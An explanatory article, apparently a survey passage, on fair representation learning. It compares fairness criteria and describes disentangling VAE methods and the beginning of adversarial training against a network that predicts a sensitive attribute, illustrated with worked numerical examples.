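# Fair representation learning: disentanglement, adversarial training and kernel methods compared

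## What a fair representation is

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that converts data about people into a new set of numbers, called a representation. The representation should reveal nothing about a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age, but still help predict something else, such as income or disease. A lender or a hospital can then train an ordinary classifier on the new numbers instead of the original records. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first algorithm for learning such a representation.

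### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting the sensitive column before training a model, an approach called fairness through unawareness, fails because other columns carry the same information. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of American ZIP codes, which correlate with ethnicity. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) adds people's names, which often reveal gender or ethnicity.

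Suppose a town has two postcodes, and 90 per cent of one group live in the northern one while 90 per cent of the other group live in the southern one. A lender who deletes the group column and approves everyone from the north approves 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. This can happen unintentionally, because a model trained only for accuracy will put weight on the postcode if northerners repaid more often in the past. Deleting the postcode too doesn't solve the problem, since a model can combine weaker hints from first names, schools and commuting times. Someone has to find the traces of group membership in all the other columns, which requires knowing people's groups.

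### Who makes the representation and who uses it

X is a person's record, S is the sensitive attribute, Y is the target a classifier should predict, and Z is the representation an encoder computes from X. For simplicity, S and Y are either 0 or 1.

A trusted party holds X and S, trains the encoder and releases Z. Users receive Z and train whatever classifier they like on their own labels Y. Zemel and colleagues call the two sides an impartial party and a vendor. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, call them a data owner and a vendor, and distinguish an indifferent vendor, who wants accuracy and ignores fairness, from an adversarial vendor, who tries to discriminate. Guarding against the adversarial vendor also covers the indifferent one, because a classifier trained for accuracy cannot treat the groups more unequally than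 one built for that purpose. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, add a data regulator, to whom the producer reports fairness guarantees, and point out that the producer need not have Y.

This division of labour is the main argument for fair representations. Cerrato and colleagues argue that other tools are often better where one organisation both prepares the data and makes the decision. Correcting a finished model's predictions is provably optimal if the law and the situation allow the use of S at decision time, and neural encoders are hard to interpret in the high-stakes uses where people want reasons. They see the unique advantage of fair representations as allowing a trusted party to distribute data and let others use it however they like. This is a demanding standard, because fairness has to hold for every classifier that anyone might train. *Fair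 Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalises it by calling a representation ε-fair only if the difference between groups in positive predictions is at most ε for every downstream model and task.

### Parity, odds and base rates

That difference is the **demographic parity gap**. For a classifier with prediction Ŷ, it equals |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)|, and demographic parity holds when it is zero. **Equalized odds** requires the true positive rate P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) and the false positive rate P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) to be the same in both groups. The **base-rate gap**, |P(Y = 1 | S = 0) − P(Y = 1 | S = 1)|, depends only on the data.

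Take 200 loan applicants, 100 in each group, with Y = 1 for those who would repay, and two lending rules.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Rule A approves: repayers / defaulters | 48 / 8 | 24 / 14 |
| Rule A approves in total | 56 | 38 |
| Rule B approves: repayers / defaulters | 42 / 6 | 27 / 21 |
| Rule B approves in total | 48 | 48 |

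The base-rate gap is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Rule A has a demographic parity gap of 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18. It satisfies equalized odds exactly, because its true positive rates (48/60 and 24/30) are both 0.80 and its false positive rates (8/40 and 14/70) are both 0.20. Rule B has a demographic parity gap of zero but violates equalized odds, because its true positive rates are 0.70 and 0.90 and its false positive rates are 0.15 and 0.30.

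Papers condense those last four numbers in different ways, which makes their results harder to compare. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) takes the larger of the two differences, which gives rule B an equalized-odds gap of 0.20. Madras and colleagues add the two differences and would get 0.35. *MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2023) averages the differences over the two target classes and subtracts that average from one, so higher is better, and would give 0.825.

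Which criterion to want is a matter of dispute. A perfect predictor would approve the 60 and the 30, satisfying equalized odds with a parity gap of 0.30; demographic parity rules it out, and so forces some error on any classifier whenever base rates differ. Kilbertus gives two further complaints. Parity is too weak, because an employer can satisfy it by interviewing the best-qualified tenth of one group and the worst-qualified tenth of the other. It can also be too strong. At Berkeley in the 1970s women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, and within individual departments they did slightly better, so a parity rule would have corrected a difference that the departments' own decisions did not produce. (Kilbertus adds that the choice of department may have unfair causes of its own.)

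Equalized odds has the opposite weakness, because it relies on Y being accurate. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that data on reoffending show who was arrested, and that police arrest more people where they patrol more heavily. Equalizing error rates against a skewed label does not correct the skew.

Some researchers also confuse the two criteria. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) sorted 415 papers by whether they address predictions that depend on the attribute (the concern of demographic parity) or performance that varies between groups (the concern of equalized odds). It counted 253 papers on uneven performance and 246 on dependence on a known, labelled attribute, with some counted in both. It also found several that cited one problem as their motivation and then worked on the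 other.

### What independence buys

The central claim of the field is that if Z is statistically independent of S, every classifier built on Z satisfies demographic parity. A classifier that uses only Z approves exactly the people whose z falls in some region A of the representation space, so its approval rate in group s is P(Z ∈ A | S = s). Under independence, this rate is the same for both groups for any A, so the demographic parity gap is zero. This holds whatever the user's model, motives or choice of Y.

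If the two groups have different distributions of Z, some region of Z is more likely in one group than in the other, and a classifier that approves only that region will approve the groups at different rates. The largest such difference over all regions is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions, which equals the largest gap in approval rates that any classifier using Z could produce. At a distance of 0.05, no classifier's approval rates for the two groups can differ by more than five percentage points.

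Two conditions are easy to overlook. The user must work from Z alone, since adding the postcode back also restores the information it carries about the sensitive attribute. The independence must also hold in the population. Luo and colleagues warn that a bound estimated on training data can be too low because of overfitting, and then fail on new people.

Equalized odds needs Z to be independent of S *within each value of Y*. Z must have the same distribution in both groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. The region argument then applies separately to repayers and defaulters, as Zhao and colleagues prove. Overall independence of Z and S is the wrong condition. Suppose Z is the decision of rule B above. It equals 1 for 48 people in each group, so it is exactly independent of S, but a user who approves when Z = 1 reproduces rule B's true positive rates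 of 0.70 and 0.90.

Now let Z be the decision of rule A. It meets the within-Y condition, but it equals 1 for 56 people in one group and 38 in the other, so it carries information about S. A group's approval rate is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the remaining share times the false positive rate. When the groups share both rates, the parity gap is the difference between the true and false positive rates times the base-rate gap, here 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. The parity gap therefore can never exceed the base-rate gap, a result that Zhao and colleagues also give. A useful representation built for equalized odds must also carry some trace of S when base rates differ, so a probe (a classifier trained afterwards to predict S from Z) that beats chance is not by itself a sign that such a method has failed. The guarantee covers only the Y that the trusted party used in training, so it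 does not extend to a user with another target.

### The common objective

Nearly every method trains its encoder on a weighted sum, which Cerrato and colleagues write as

(1 − γ) · L(task) + γ · L(fair).

The task loss is small when a classifier on Z predicts Y well, and the fairness loss is small when Z contains little information about S. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the fairness loss counts relative to the task loss. At γ = 0 the objective is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training for accuracy. Researchers usually train the same model at many values of γ and plot accuracy against fairness.

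Mutual information states the ideal version of this objective. The quantity

I(Z;S) = Σₛ ∫ p(z, s) log [ p(z, s) / (p(z) p(s)) ] dz

measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The aim is to make I(Z;S) as small as possible while keeping I(Z;Y) above some level α. If S and Y are themselves related, the two demands pull against each other.

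A trusted party that cannot foresee its users' tasks has a further problem, because training an encoder for one Y does not make it keep information that only other tasks need. Madras and colleagues add a third term that penalises the encoder when a decoder cannot rebuild X from Z and S. In their transfer experiments, they used this term and got better results without the task loss.

### Prototypes, and a warning

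Zemel and colleagues had all three terms in 2013. Their model has K prototypes, points v₁ to v_K in the same space as the records. It assigns a person x to prototype k with a probability that falls with distance:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ)).

The K probabilities are the person's new representation. Training adjusts the prototypes to reduce a weighted sum of three losses. The first is the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities, summed over the prototypes. The second is the squared error in reconstructing x from the prototypes. The third is the error in predicting Y from an average of one score per prototype, weighted by the K probabilities. Because this prediction is linear in the probabilities, two groups with equal average probabilities also have equal average predictions.

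On census data, with sex as S, the probability of any prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027 at test time. To test the representation on a task it was not trained for, Zemel and colleagues removed age from the records, trained the model with income as Y, and then predicted age from the representation. Compared with a linear predictor on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7 per cent and the parity gap by more than 97 per cent. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline on census data from Alabama.

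If the trusted party released one prototype per person, drawn at random with the stated probabilities, a value of zero for the first loss would mean full independence. In the transfer test, however, the classifier received the probabilities themselves, and a loss of zero only requires their averages to match.

A representation can have the same mean in every group and still reveal group membership. Suppose everyone in group 0 gets z = 0, and each person in group 1 gets z = −1 or z = +1 with equal chance. The mean of z is 0 in both groups, so any linear score a + bz has the same average in both. With groups of equal size, a logistic regression trained to predict the group S from z has b = 0 and does no better than chance. Yet z² equals S for everyone. A classifier that approves whenever z differs from 0 approves nobody in group 0 and everybody in group 1, a demographic parity gap of 1, the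 largest possible. Even approving only when z is above one half gives a gap of 0.5. This dependence is easy to see in one dimension but harder to see in hundreds, and a method removes only the kinds of dependence that its fairness loss can detect.

### Three substitutes for mutual information

Nobody can compute I(Z;S) exactly for a neural encoder from a finite sample, so each family of methods puts something else in its place.

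- **Disentanglement** trains a generative model, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes data as random latent variables and learns to reconstruct the data from them, so that S sits in one part of the code, and discards that part.
- **Adversarial training** sets the encoder against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict S from Z, as Madras and colleagues do.
- **Kernel methods** use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are, to measure how far apart the groups lie or how reliably a statistical test could tell them apart, and train the encoder to shrink that number; Deka and Sutherland take the second route.

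Researchers are still developing new kernel methods. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the directions that separate the groups in a kernel feature space and projects them out of an existing model's representation. The families of methods also overlap. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides the representation into a part for prediction and a part that absorbs S, much as a disentangling method would, but guides the division with a kernel measure of dependence.

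### The datasets

Four datasets recur in the experiments.

- **Adult** has 45,222 records from the 1994 US census; Y is an income above $50,000 and S is sex, with base rates of 31.0 per cent for men and 11.3 per cent for women.
- **COMPAS** holds the criminal records of several thousand people in Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica published; Y is reoffending within two years and S is race, with base rates of 40.0 per cent for white and 52.9 per cent for black defendants.
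- **Heritage Health** consists of insurance claims and physicians' records, and the name covers more than one task: Zemel and colleagues predicted whether any of 147,473 patients would spend a day in hospital, with S marking those over 65, while Madras and colleagues used some 60,000 patients, a split at 70, and the Charlson index, a score of the risk of death from a patient's illnesses.
- **CelebA** is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces; Shkabrii and colleagues predict whether the person is smiling, with gender as S.

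## Isolating the sensitive attribute in a latent code and discarding it

Nearly all disentangling methods start from the variational autoencoder (VAE).

### How a variational autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses a record x into a short vector z and a decoder that rebuilds x from z. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution over z instead of a single point.

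1. The encoder takes x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the code. These define a normal distribution, q(z|x).
2. The model draws a random z from this distribution by computing z = μ + σε, where ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Because all the randomness sits in ε, the optimiser can still work out how a small change in μ or σ would change the result.
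3. The decoder takes z and outputs a probability distribution over possible records, p(x|z).
4. The optimiser adjusts both networks to raise the objective

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

E[log p(x|z)] is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder gives the original record a high probability. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution of one person's code with a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution in every dimension. In one dimension, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

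If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for everyone, the KL term is zero and z carries no information about x. A dimension that puts someone at μ = 2 with σ = 0.5 adds ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32 to the KL term. Training therefore keeps a detail of x in z only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the KL term.

### Handing the attribute to the decoder

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, used the KL penalty to push S out of the code z. Their decoder receives S as an extra input, so it models p(x|z, s). Because the decoder already has S, any trace of S in z increases the KL term without improving the reconstruction.

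Suppose a record consists of two independent fair coin flips, S and U. A code that stores both flips takes two bits, while one that stores only U takes one. A decoder that has S can rebuild the record just as well from the shorter code, so the objective favours dropping S.

This scheme can also discard information that a later classifier needs. If S and Y correlate, the decoder may already be able to infer from S much of what predicts Y, and Louizos and colleagues warn that the resulting code can be random or degenerate with respect to Y. They therefore add a second layer, in which the code, now called z₁, is itself generated from the label Y and another latent variable, z₂. A classifier learns to predict Y from z₁ while the rest of the model trains. The model can also use records without labels by filling in Y from its own predictions.

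The model's prior assumes that z₁ and S are independent, but the codes the encoder produces can still depend on S. Training encourages the encoder to put information about Y in z₁, and when Y and S are correlated, that information also helps predict S. In the lending example, even if the code contained only Y, a probe could guess group 0 for every repayer and group 1 for every defaulter and be right about 130 of the 200 applicants (60 repayers and 70 defaulters).

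Louizos and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel distance between the two groups' distributions of z₁. The penalty acts on the codes themselves, whereas the prior only specifies how they should be distributed.

"The Variational Fair Autoencoder" compares its model with the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, probing both representations with logistic regression and with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that can pick up non-linear patterns. On Adult, the prototypes gave the highest accuracy on Y and the smallest parity gap, but the random forest could still recover S from them. The autoencoder removed S best, and adding the MMD penalty cut its parity gap considerably. Heritage Health was less informative about accuracy because only 15 per cent of patients were admitted to hospital and every classifier seemed to predict "no admission"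 for everyone.

Removing S can even raise accuracy when S is a pure nuisance. One test used photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, with the lighting as S and the person's identity as Y. Accuracy on identity rose from 78 to 84.6 per cent. Accuracy on the lighting fell from 96.1 to 56.5 per cent with logistic regression and from 95.2 to 43.5 per cent with a random forest. Chance would give 20 per cent, so the code still contained a good deal of information about the lighting.

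### A bound on I(Z;S) without an adversary

The MMD penalty works, but Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, call it somewhat ad hoc. They derived a penalty from the mutual information I(Z;S) itself. Their encoder sees only X, so once X is known, Z holds nothing further about S. The rules of mutual information then give

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + H(X|Z,S),

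where H is entropy, the uncertainty about one variable that remains when the others are known. I(Z;X) is the amount of information the code stores. H(X|S) depends only on the data. H(X|Z,S) is the uncertainty about the record that remains for someone who has both the code and S. Nobody can compute that last quantity, but no decoder can have a smaller average error than it, so

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) − E[log p(x|z, s)].

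A trusted party can therefore push down a ceiling on I(Z;S) by compressing the code while rebuilding X from Z and S together. For the record made of two coin flips, H(X|S) is one bit, and the exact formula gives these values in bits:

| Code stores | Information stored, I(Z;X) | Uncertainty left, given Z and S | I(Z;S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and U | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
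| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is as low for a code that stores nothing as for one that stores U, so the rest of the objective has to reward keeping useful information. The H(X|S) term in the bound is constant during training, so the optimiser can ignore it, but its value is unknown for real data, and so we can't calculate the bound itself even as training lowers it.

Moyer and colleagues estimate I(Z;X) by comparing each person's code distribution with those of the others in the same batch. These distributions are all normal, so each comparison has an exact formula. The method needs S only during training.

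An adversary instead bounds I(Z;S) from below. I(Z;S) equals H(S) − H(S|Z), where H(S|Z) is the expected log loss of the best possible predictor of S from Z. A real adversary can do no better than that predictor, so it detects at most the true leakage. Training that drives the detected leakage to zero may therefore leave plenty that the adversary missed.

Moyer and colleagues tested this by training fresh probes on finished representations. On Adult, with sex as S, the results in per cent were:

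| | Probe's accuracy on S | Accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 67.5 | 75.2 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 88.2 | 84.2 |
| Adversarial method of Xie and colleagues (2017) | 88.8 | 83.1 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 77.6 | 84.2 |

The disentanglement method leaked the least information about the sensitive attribute without losing accuracy, but a probe still predicted the attribute ten percentage points more accurately than guessing the majority class. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, the methods performed about equally.

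The poor figure for the Variational Fair Autoencoder comes largely from the strength of the probe. Using logistic regression, as Louizos and colleagues had, Moyer and colleagues could reproduce the low leakage of the earlier paper, but they could not do so with deeper networks. They also failed to reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported for the adversarial method. The adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted S badly, but a new one trained afterwards predicted it easily. Moyer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger probe.

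### The Flexibly Fair VAE

All these methods require choosing the sensitive attribute before training. A trusted party whose users must protect sex in one application and a combination of age and race in another would have to train a new encoder for each. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, proposed the Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE), which learns one code and leaves the choice of attribute until after training.

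The code has two parts, [z, b]. The part b contains one number bⱼ for each sensitive attribute Sⱼ, and z contains everything else. As in an ordinary VAE, z is random. Each bⱼ is a fixed function of x, because adding noise to b brought no benefit in their experiments. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z, b)] + α E[log p(s|b)] − γ KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) ∏ⱼ q(bⱼ)) − KL(q(z, b|x) ‖ p(z, b)).

- **Reconstruction.** The decoder has to rebuild x from the whole code, z and b together.
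- **Predictiveness.** A logistic function turns each bⱼ into a probability that Sⱼ = 1. This step has no weights of its own and uses no other part of the code, so the encoder has to put the information about Sⱼ into bⱼ. The weight α sets how much this counts.
- **Disentanglement.** This term, with weight γ, is the total correlation between z and the numbers in b. It is zero only when z and all the bⱼ are independent of one another. The dimensions inside z may correlate freely, since nobody needs to delete them separately.
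- **Prior.** The last term is the usual VAE price on information.

Both terms are needed because predictiveness alone would put S into b but allow a second copy to stay in z, while disentanglement alone would separate the parts without determining which of them holds S. With both, if bⱼ determines Sⱼ and z is independent of bⱼ, then z is independent of Sⱼ. If bⱼ captures Sⱼ only partly, z can still contain the remaining information about Sⱼ.

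No formula gives the total correlation directly, because q(z, b) is the distribution of codes over the whole population. Creager and colleagues estimate it with a classifier, using a technique from an earlier method called FactorVAE. They copy a batch of codes and, in the copy, shuffle z among the people in the batch, then shuffle each bⱼ separately. A shuffled row might combine Anna's z with Ben's b₁ and Carla's b₂. The batch still contains the same values of z and each bⱼ, but any dependence between them is gone.

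A classifier then learns to tell real rows from shuffled ones. If it learns well, its log odds that a row is real approximate log [q(z, b) / (q(z) ∏ⱼ q(bⱼ))], and their average over real rows estimates the total correlation. A classifier that gives every real row a probability of 0.75 yields an estimate of ln 3 = 1.10, while one that can only give 0.5 yields zero. Training alternates between the classifier and the encoder, which changes the codes to lower the estimate. FFVAE therefore trains two networks against each other, but its classifier identifies real rows instead of predicting S. As in adversarial training, the penalty misses any dependence that the classifier fails to detect.

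After training, deleting b₁ or replacing it with random noise adapts the representation to S₁. To protect a combination, such as women over 60, the trusted party deletes the numbers for both sex and age. It can do this without knowing the new people's attributes. The deletion has to happen before release, because the full code contains a ready-made prediction of every sensitive attribute.

### How well the deletion works

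Creager and colleagues tested FFVAE by freezing the encoder, deleting the parts of the code reserved for S and training a small neural network to predict a Y that the encoder had never seen. They compared it with two VAEs that use no labels of S: β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a factor β of at least one, and FactorVAE, which penalises the total correlation among all dimensions. Neither reserves part of its code for S, so in each they deleted the dimension most correlated with S. The third baseline was FFVAE without the disentanglement term.

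The first dataset, DSpritesUnfair, contains synthetic images of white shapes on a black background. Creager and colleagues sampled it so that shape correlated with horizontal position. The target was position, and the sensitive attributes were shape and size. For size, which did not correlate with position, every model achieved high accuracy and a low parity gap. For shape, FFVAE removed almost the whole gap with very little loss of accuracy, while no baseline reduced it by more than about 0.05.

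Raising α, the weight on predictiveness, also made shape harder to predict from the rest of the code. Raising the other weight, γ, improved disentanglement only when α was at least 300. At low α it made disentanglement worse, probably because training became unstable.

Communities and Crime, a dataset of statistics on 1,994 American neighbourhoods, is a harder test. The target was the violent crime rate, and the sensitive attributes were the share of Black residents, the income per head of Black residents and the share of residents who do not speak English well. These three attributes correlated with one another. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the baselines, probably because it used the sensitive attributes in training, but not for every combination of attributes.

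On CelebA, the target was heavy make-up and the sensitive attributes were "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male". Creager and colleagues compared FFVAE and β-VAE on three single attributes and twelve combinations of two, and neither method was consistently better. With men without glasses as the sensitive group, FFVAE was more accurate at every level of the parity gap. With people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, FFVAE found no solution with a low gap. The classifier on shuffled batches did not scale to these images, so the researchers replaced it with a direct but biased estimate of the total correlation.

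They also found that training the downstream classifier on the encoder's means raised accuracy but made the parity gap much worse, so they had to give the classifier a fresh random draw of each code in every batch. Louizos and colleagues had likewise predicted from a random draw, because the extra noise helped to hide S. Releasing the means is therefore a problem for a trusted party, because users receive a less fair representation than the one the training objective described.

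### Disentanglement without labels

The baselines' failure on DSpritesUnfair has a theoretical explanation. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can reliably disentangle data without labels unless it makes further assumptions about the model and the data.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose two independent standard normal factors, z₁ and z₂, generate the data, and S = 1 whenever z₁ is positive. Let u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent standard normal variables, and a decoder that first converts u and v back into z₁ and z₂ produces the same records, so both codes fit the data equally well. Deleting z₁ removes S, but deleting u leaves v, and a probe that guesses S from the sign of v is right 75 per cent of the time.

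The theorem applies to every prior with two or more independent dimensions. For each such prior, there are infinitely many ways to recode the factors so that every new dimension depends on every old one, while the distribution of the data stays the same. Labels of S make it possible to distinguish between these codings, and FFVAE uses them for this in its predictiveness term.

Locatello and colleagues then tested existing methods in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each, for a total of 12,600 models. The method explained on average 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Settings that scored best on one dataset did only slightly better than random choice on another. They won or tied in 59.3 per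 cent of trials when the same metric was used on both datasets, and in 54.9 per cent when the metrics differed. Someone without labels therefore cannot tell a good run from a bad one. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

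The experiments also agree with what Creager and colleagues saw on CelebA. As the penalty grew, the total correlation among randomly drawn codes generally fell, while the total correlation among the means generally rose. The only exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means.

Imperfect disentanglement may still be useful for fairness when nobody has recorded S. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 90,000 classifiers on the codes of the same 12,600 models. Each time, one factor of the images, such as colour or size, served as Y and another as S. Y and S were always independent, and training did not use S.

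Even though the base-rate gap is zero in this setting, a classifier can be unfair if the records mix Y and S. Suppose Y and S are independent fair coin flips, and each record shows only whether at least one of them came up 1. The most accurate classifier predicts Y = 1 whenever at least one did, so it gives a positive prediction to everyone with S = 1 and to half of those with S = 0, a parity gap of 0.5. No representation could repair this extreme case without losing accuracy, because the record does not contain Y separately. But if a code keeps Y and S in separate dimensions, the best classifier can ignore the one that holds S.

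The study measured unfairness as the average total variation distance between each group's predictions and the predictions for everyone. For two equal groups and a yes-or-no prediction, this is half the parity gap. Unfairness reached 15 to 25 per cent on five of the seven datasets. Five of the six disentanglement scores correlated with lower unfairness on every dataset. More disentangled codes also gave more accurate predictions, so the study compared each model with the five closest to it in accuracy. In this comparison, the correlation with lower unfairness was weaker and no longer held for some scores on two datasets, but it mostly remained.

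This suggests a way to choose a model without labels of S. For a given dataset and seed, the classifier with the highest accuracy on Y was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2 per cent of the time. The rule depends on Y and S being independent. Where they correlate, a classifier can gain accuracy by using S, so the most accurate one may be the least fair.

### When the attribute and the target correlate

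Most fairness problems involve such a correlation, and there the usual VAE objective works against disentanglement. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) explain this with the example of height and foot length in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. A model that stores each in its own dimension, with an independent prior for each, will generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur, and so give too little probability to real people. A model that uses one dimension for overall size and a second for small deviations from the usual proportions fits the data better. They prove that when the factors are correlated and the prior is independent, only an entangled code can match the true distribution of the data.

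"On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data" covers 4,260 models trained on synthetic images with correlated pairs of factors. When an object's size and the viewing angle were strongly correlated, even the model with the best standard disentanglement score out of 180 had two dimensions that each mixed both factors. A few labels were enough to correct a trained model. Training on pairs of images that differ in only some factors, as neighbouring video frames do, also helped. Such pairs are harder to obtain for people, since nobody can photograph the same person with a different race.

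The difficulty remains even with full labels. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no encoder can put correlated factors into independent parts of a code. If one part determines S, another determines Y, and S and Y correlate, then the two parts also correlate. FFVAE's disentanglement term therefore has to remove some information about Y from z. A trusted party who wants demographic parity has to accept that loss, but one who wants equalized odds does not, because equalized odds permits the dependence on S that runs through Y. The paper proposes aiming for conditional independence between the parts instead.

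*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) splits the latent code into four parts: z_Y for the target Y, z_S for the sensitive attribute S, z_R for information the two share, and z_X for the rest. One classifier predicts Y from z_Y and z_R, and another predicts S from z_S and z_R. Two "opponent" classifiers test for leaks by predicting S from z_Y and Y from z_S, and the encoder learns to make their predictions as uncertain as possible. A further loss term stops z_R from absorbing everything about Y and S.

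The aim is to make the predictions of Y and S independent once z_R is known. FADES (2024) has the same aim but estimates the dependence by sorting each small batch into groups, which Ma and colleagues criticise as unstable. Their replacement also has a weakness, because the opponents do not see z_R and the encoder minimises a lower bound on the dependence, so a low value does not guarantee low dependence. The opponent that predicts S from z_Y is also effectively an adversary.

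Ma and colleagues compared six earlier disentangling methods with theirs on four image datasets. On CelebA, with smiling as Y and gender as S, the results for CAD-VAE and three of the others were:

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-VAE (2026) | 0.939 | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| FADES (2024) | 0.918 | 0.034 | 0.135 |
| FairDisCo (2022) | 0.839 | 0.074 | 0.051 |
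| FFVAE (2019) | 0.892 | 0.076 | 0.072 |

CAD-VAE had the best accuracy and the smallest equalized-odds gap on all four datasets. It came second on demographic parity on all four, behind a different method each time. This is unsurprising given the design, because a classifier that uses z_R keeps the information that Y and S share, which equalized odds allows but demographic parity does not. For the same reason, users can partly recover S if a trusted party releases z_Y and z_R together.

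CAD-VAE also does worse when the correlation is stronger. On images of handwritten digits in which colour matched the digit 95 per cent of the time, its accuracy was 0.867 and its parity gap 0.167, compared with 0.984 and 0.108 in the standard version of the task. It still beat the five methods it was compared with on all three measures.

Ma and colleagues also attached their model to CLIP, a large image encoder that OpenAI had trained on pictures and captions, and left CLIP unchanged. On Facet, a benchmark for fairness in computer vision, a linear classifier on CLIP's output had an average accuracy of 65.5 per cent but an accuracy of only 1.2 per cent for the worst-served group. Adding CAD-VAE between CLIP and the classifier raised average accuracy to 70.5 per cent and worst-group accuracy to 70.0 per cent. In this setup the disentangling model is a small add-on to a general-purpose encoder,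 so a trusted party does not need to train a large generative model on its own records.

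## Training the encoder against an adversary

CAD-VAE trains its "opponent" networks against an encoder inside a larger generative model. In adversarial methods, this competition is the entire fairness loss. The adversary learns to predict S from Z, while the encoder learns to produce codes from which the adversary predicts S poorly.

### One training round

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, took the idea from domain adaptation, where S records which dataset an example came from and the aim is a classifier that works on both. Their model has an encoder, a predictor that estimates Y from Z, a decoder that rebuilds X from Z, and an adversary that outputs h(Z), a probability that S = 1. The adversary's score is

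D = E[S log h(Z) + (1 − S) log(1 − h(Z))],

which is the usual log loss with its sign reversed. A perfect adversary scores 0. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that answers one half for everybody scores −ln 2, or −0.69. The objective is a minimax problem:

min (encoder, predictor, decoder) max (adversary) [α · L(task) + β · L(reconstruction) + γ · D].

For any given encoder, the inner maximum selects the adversary that predicts S best. The outer minimum selects the encoder whose best adversary predicts S worst, after accounting for losses in task accuracy and reconstruction. Without those penalties, the encoder could succeed by giving everyone the same code.

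Training a new adversary from scratch after every change to the encoder would take far too long, so Edwards and Storkey alternate between small steps:

1. The encoder turns a random batch of records into codes.
2. The predictor estimates Y from the codes, the decoder rebuilds X, and the adversary estimates S.
3. The optimiser holds the other networks fixed and adjusts the adversary to raise D.
4. On the next batch, it holds the adversary fixed and adjusts the encoder, predictor and decoder to lower the whole objective, including D.

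Many later methods do both updates in one pass with a gradient reversal layer, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2015. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It leaves Z unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient of the adversary's loss by −γ in the backward pass.

Suppose the encoder computes z = wx and the adversary computes h = σ(uz), where σ is the logistic function. Let w, u and x all equal 1, and take a person with S = 1. The adversary outputs 0.73, and the gradient of its log loss is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 for both weights. Ordinary training with a step size of 0.1 would raise both to 1.027, which makes S easier to predict. With the reversal layer and γ = 1, u still rises to 1.027 but w falls to 0.973. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the task loss gradient, so it keeps a feature that helps predict Y more than it helps predict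 S.

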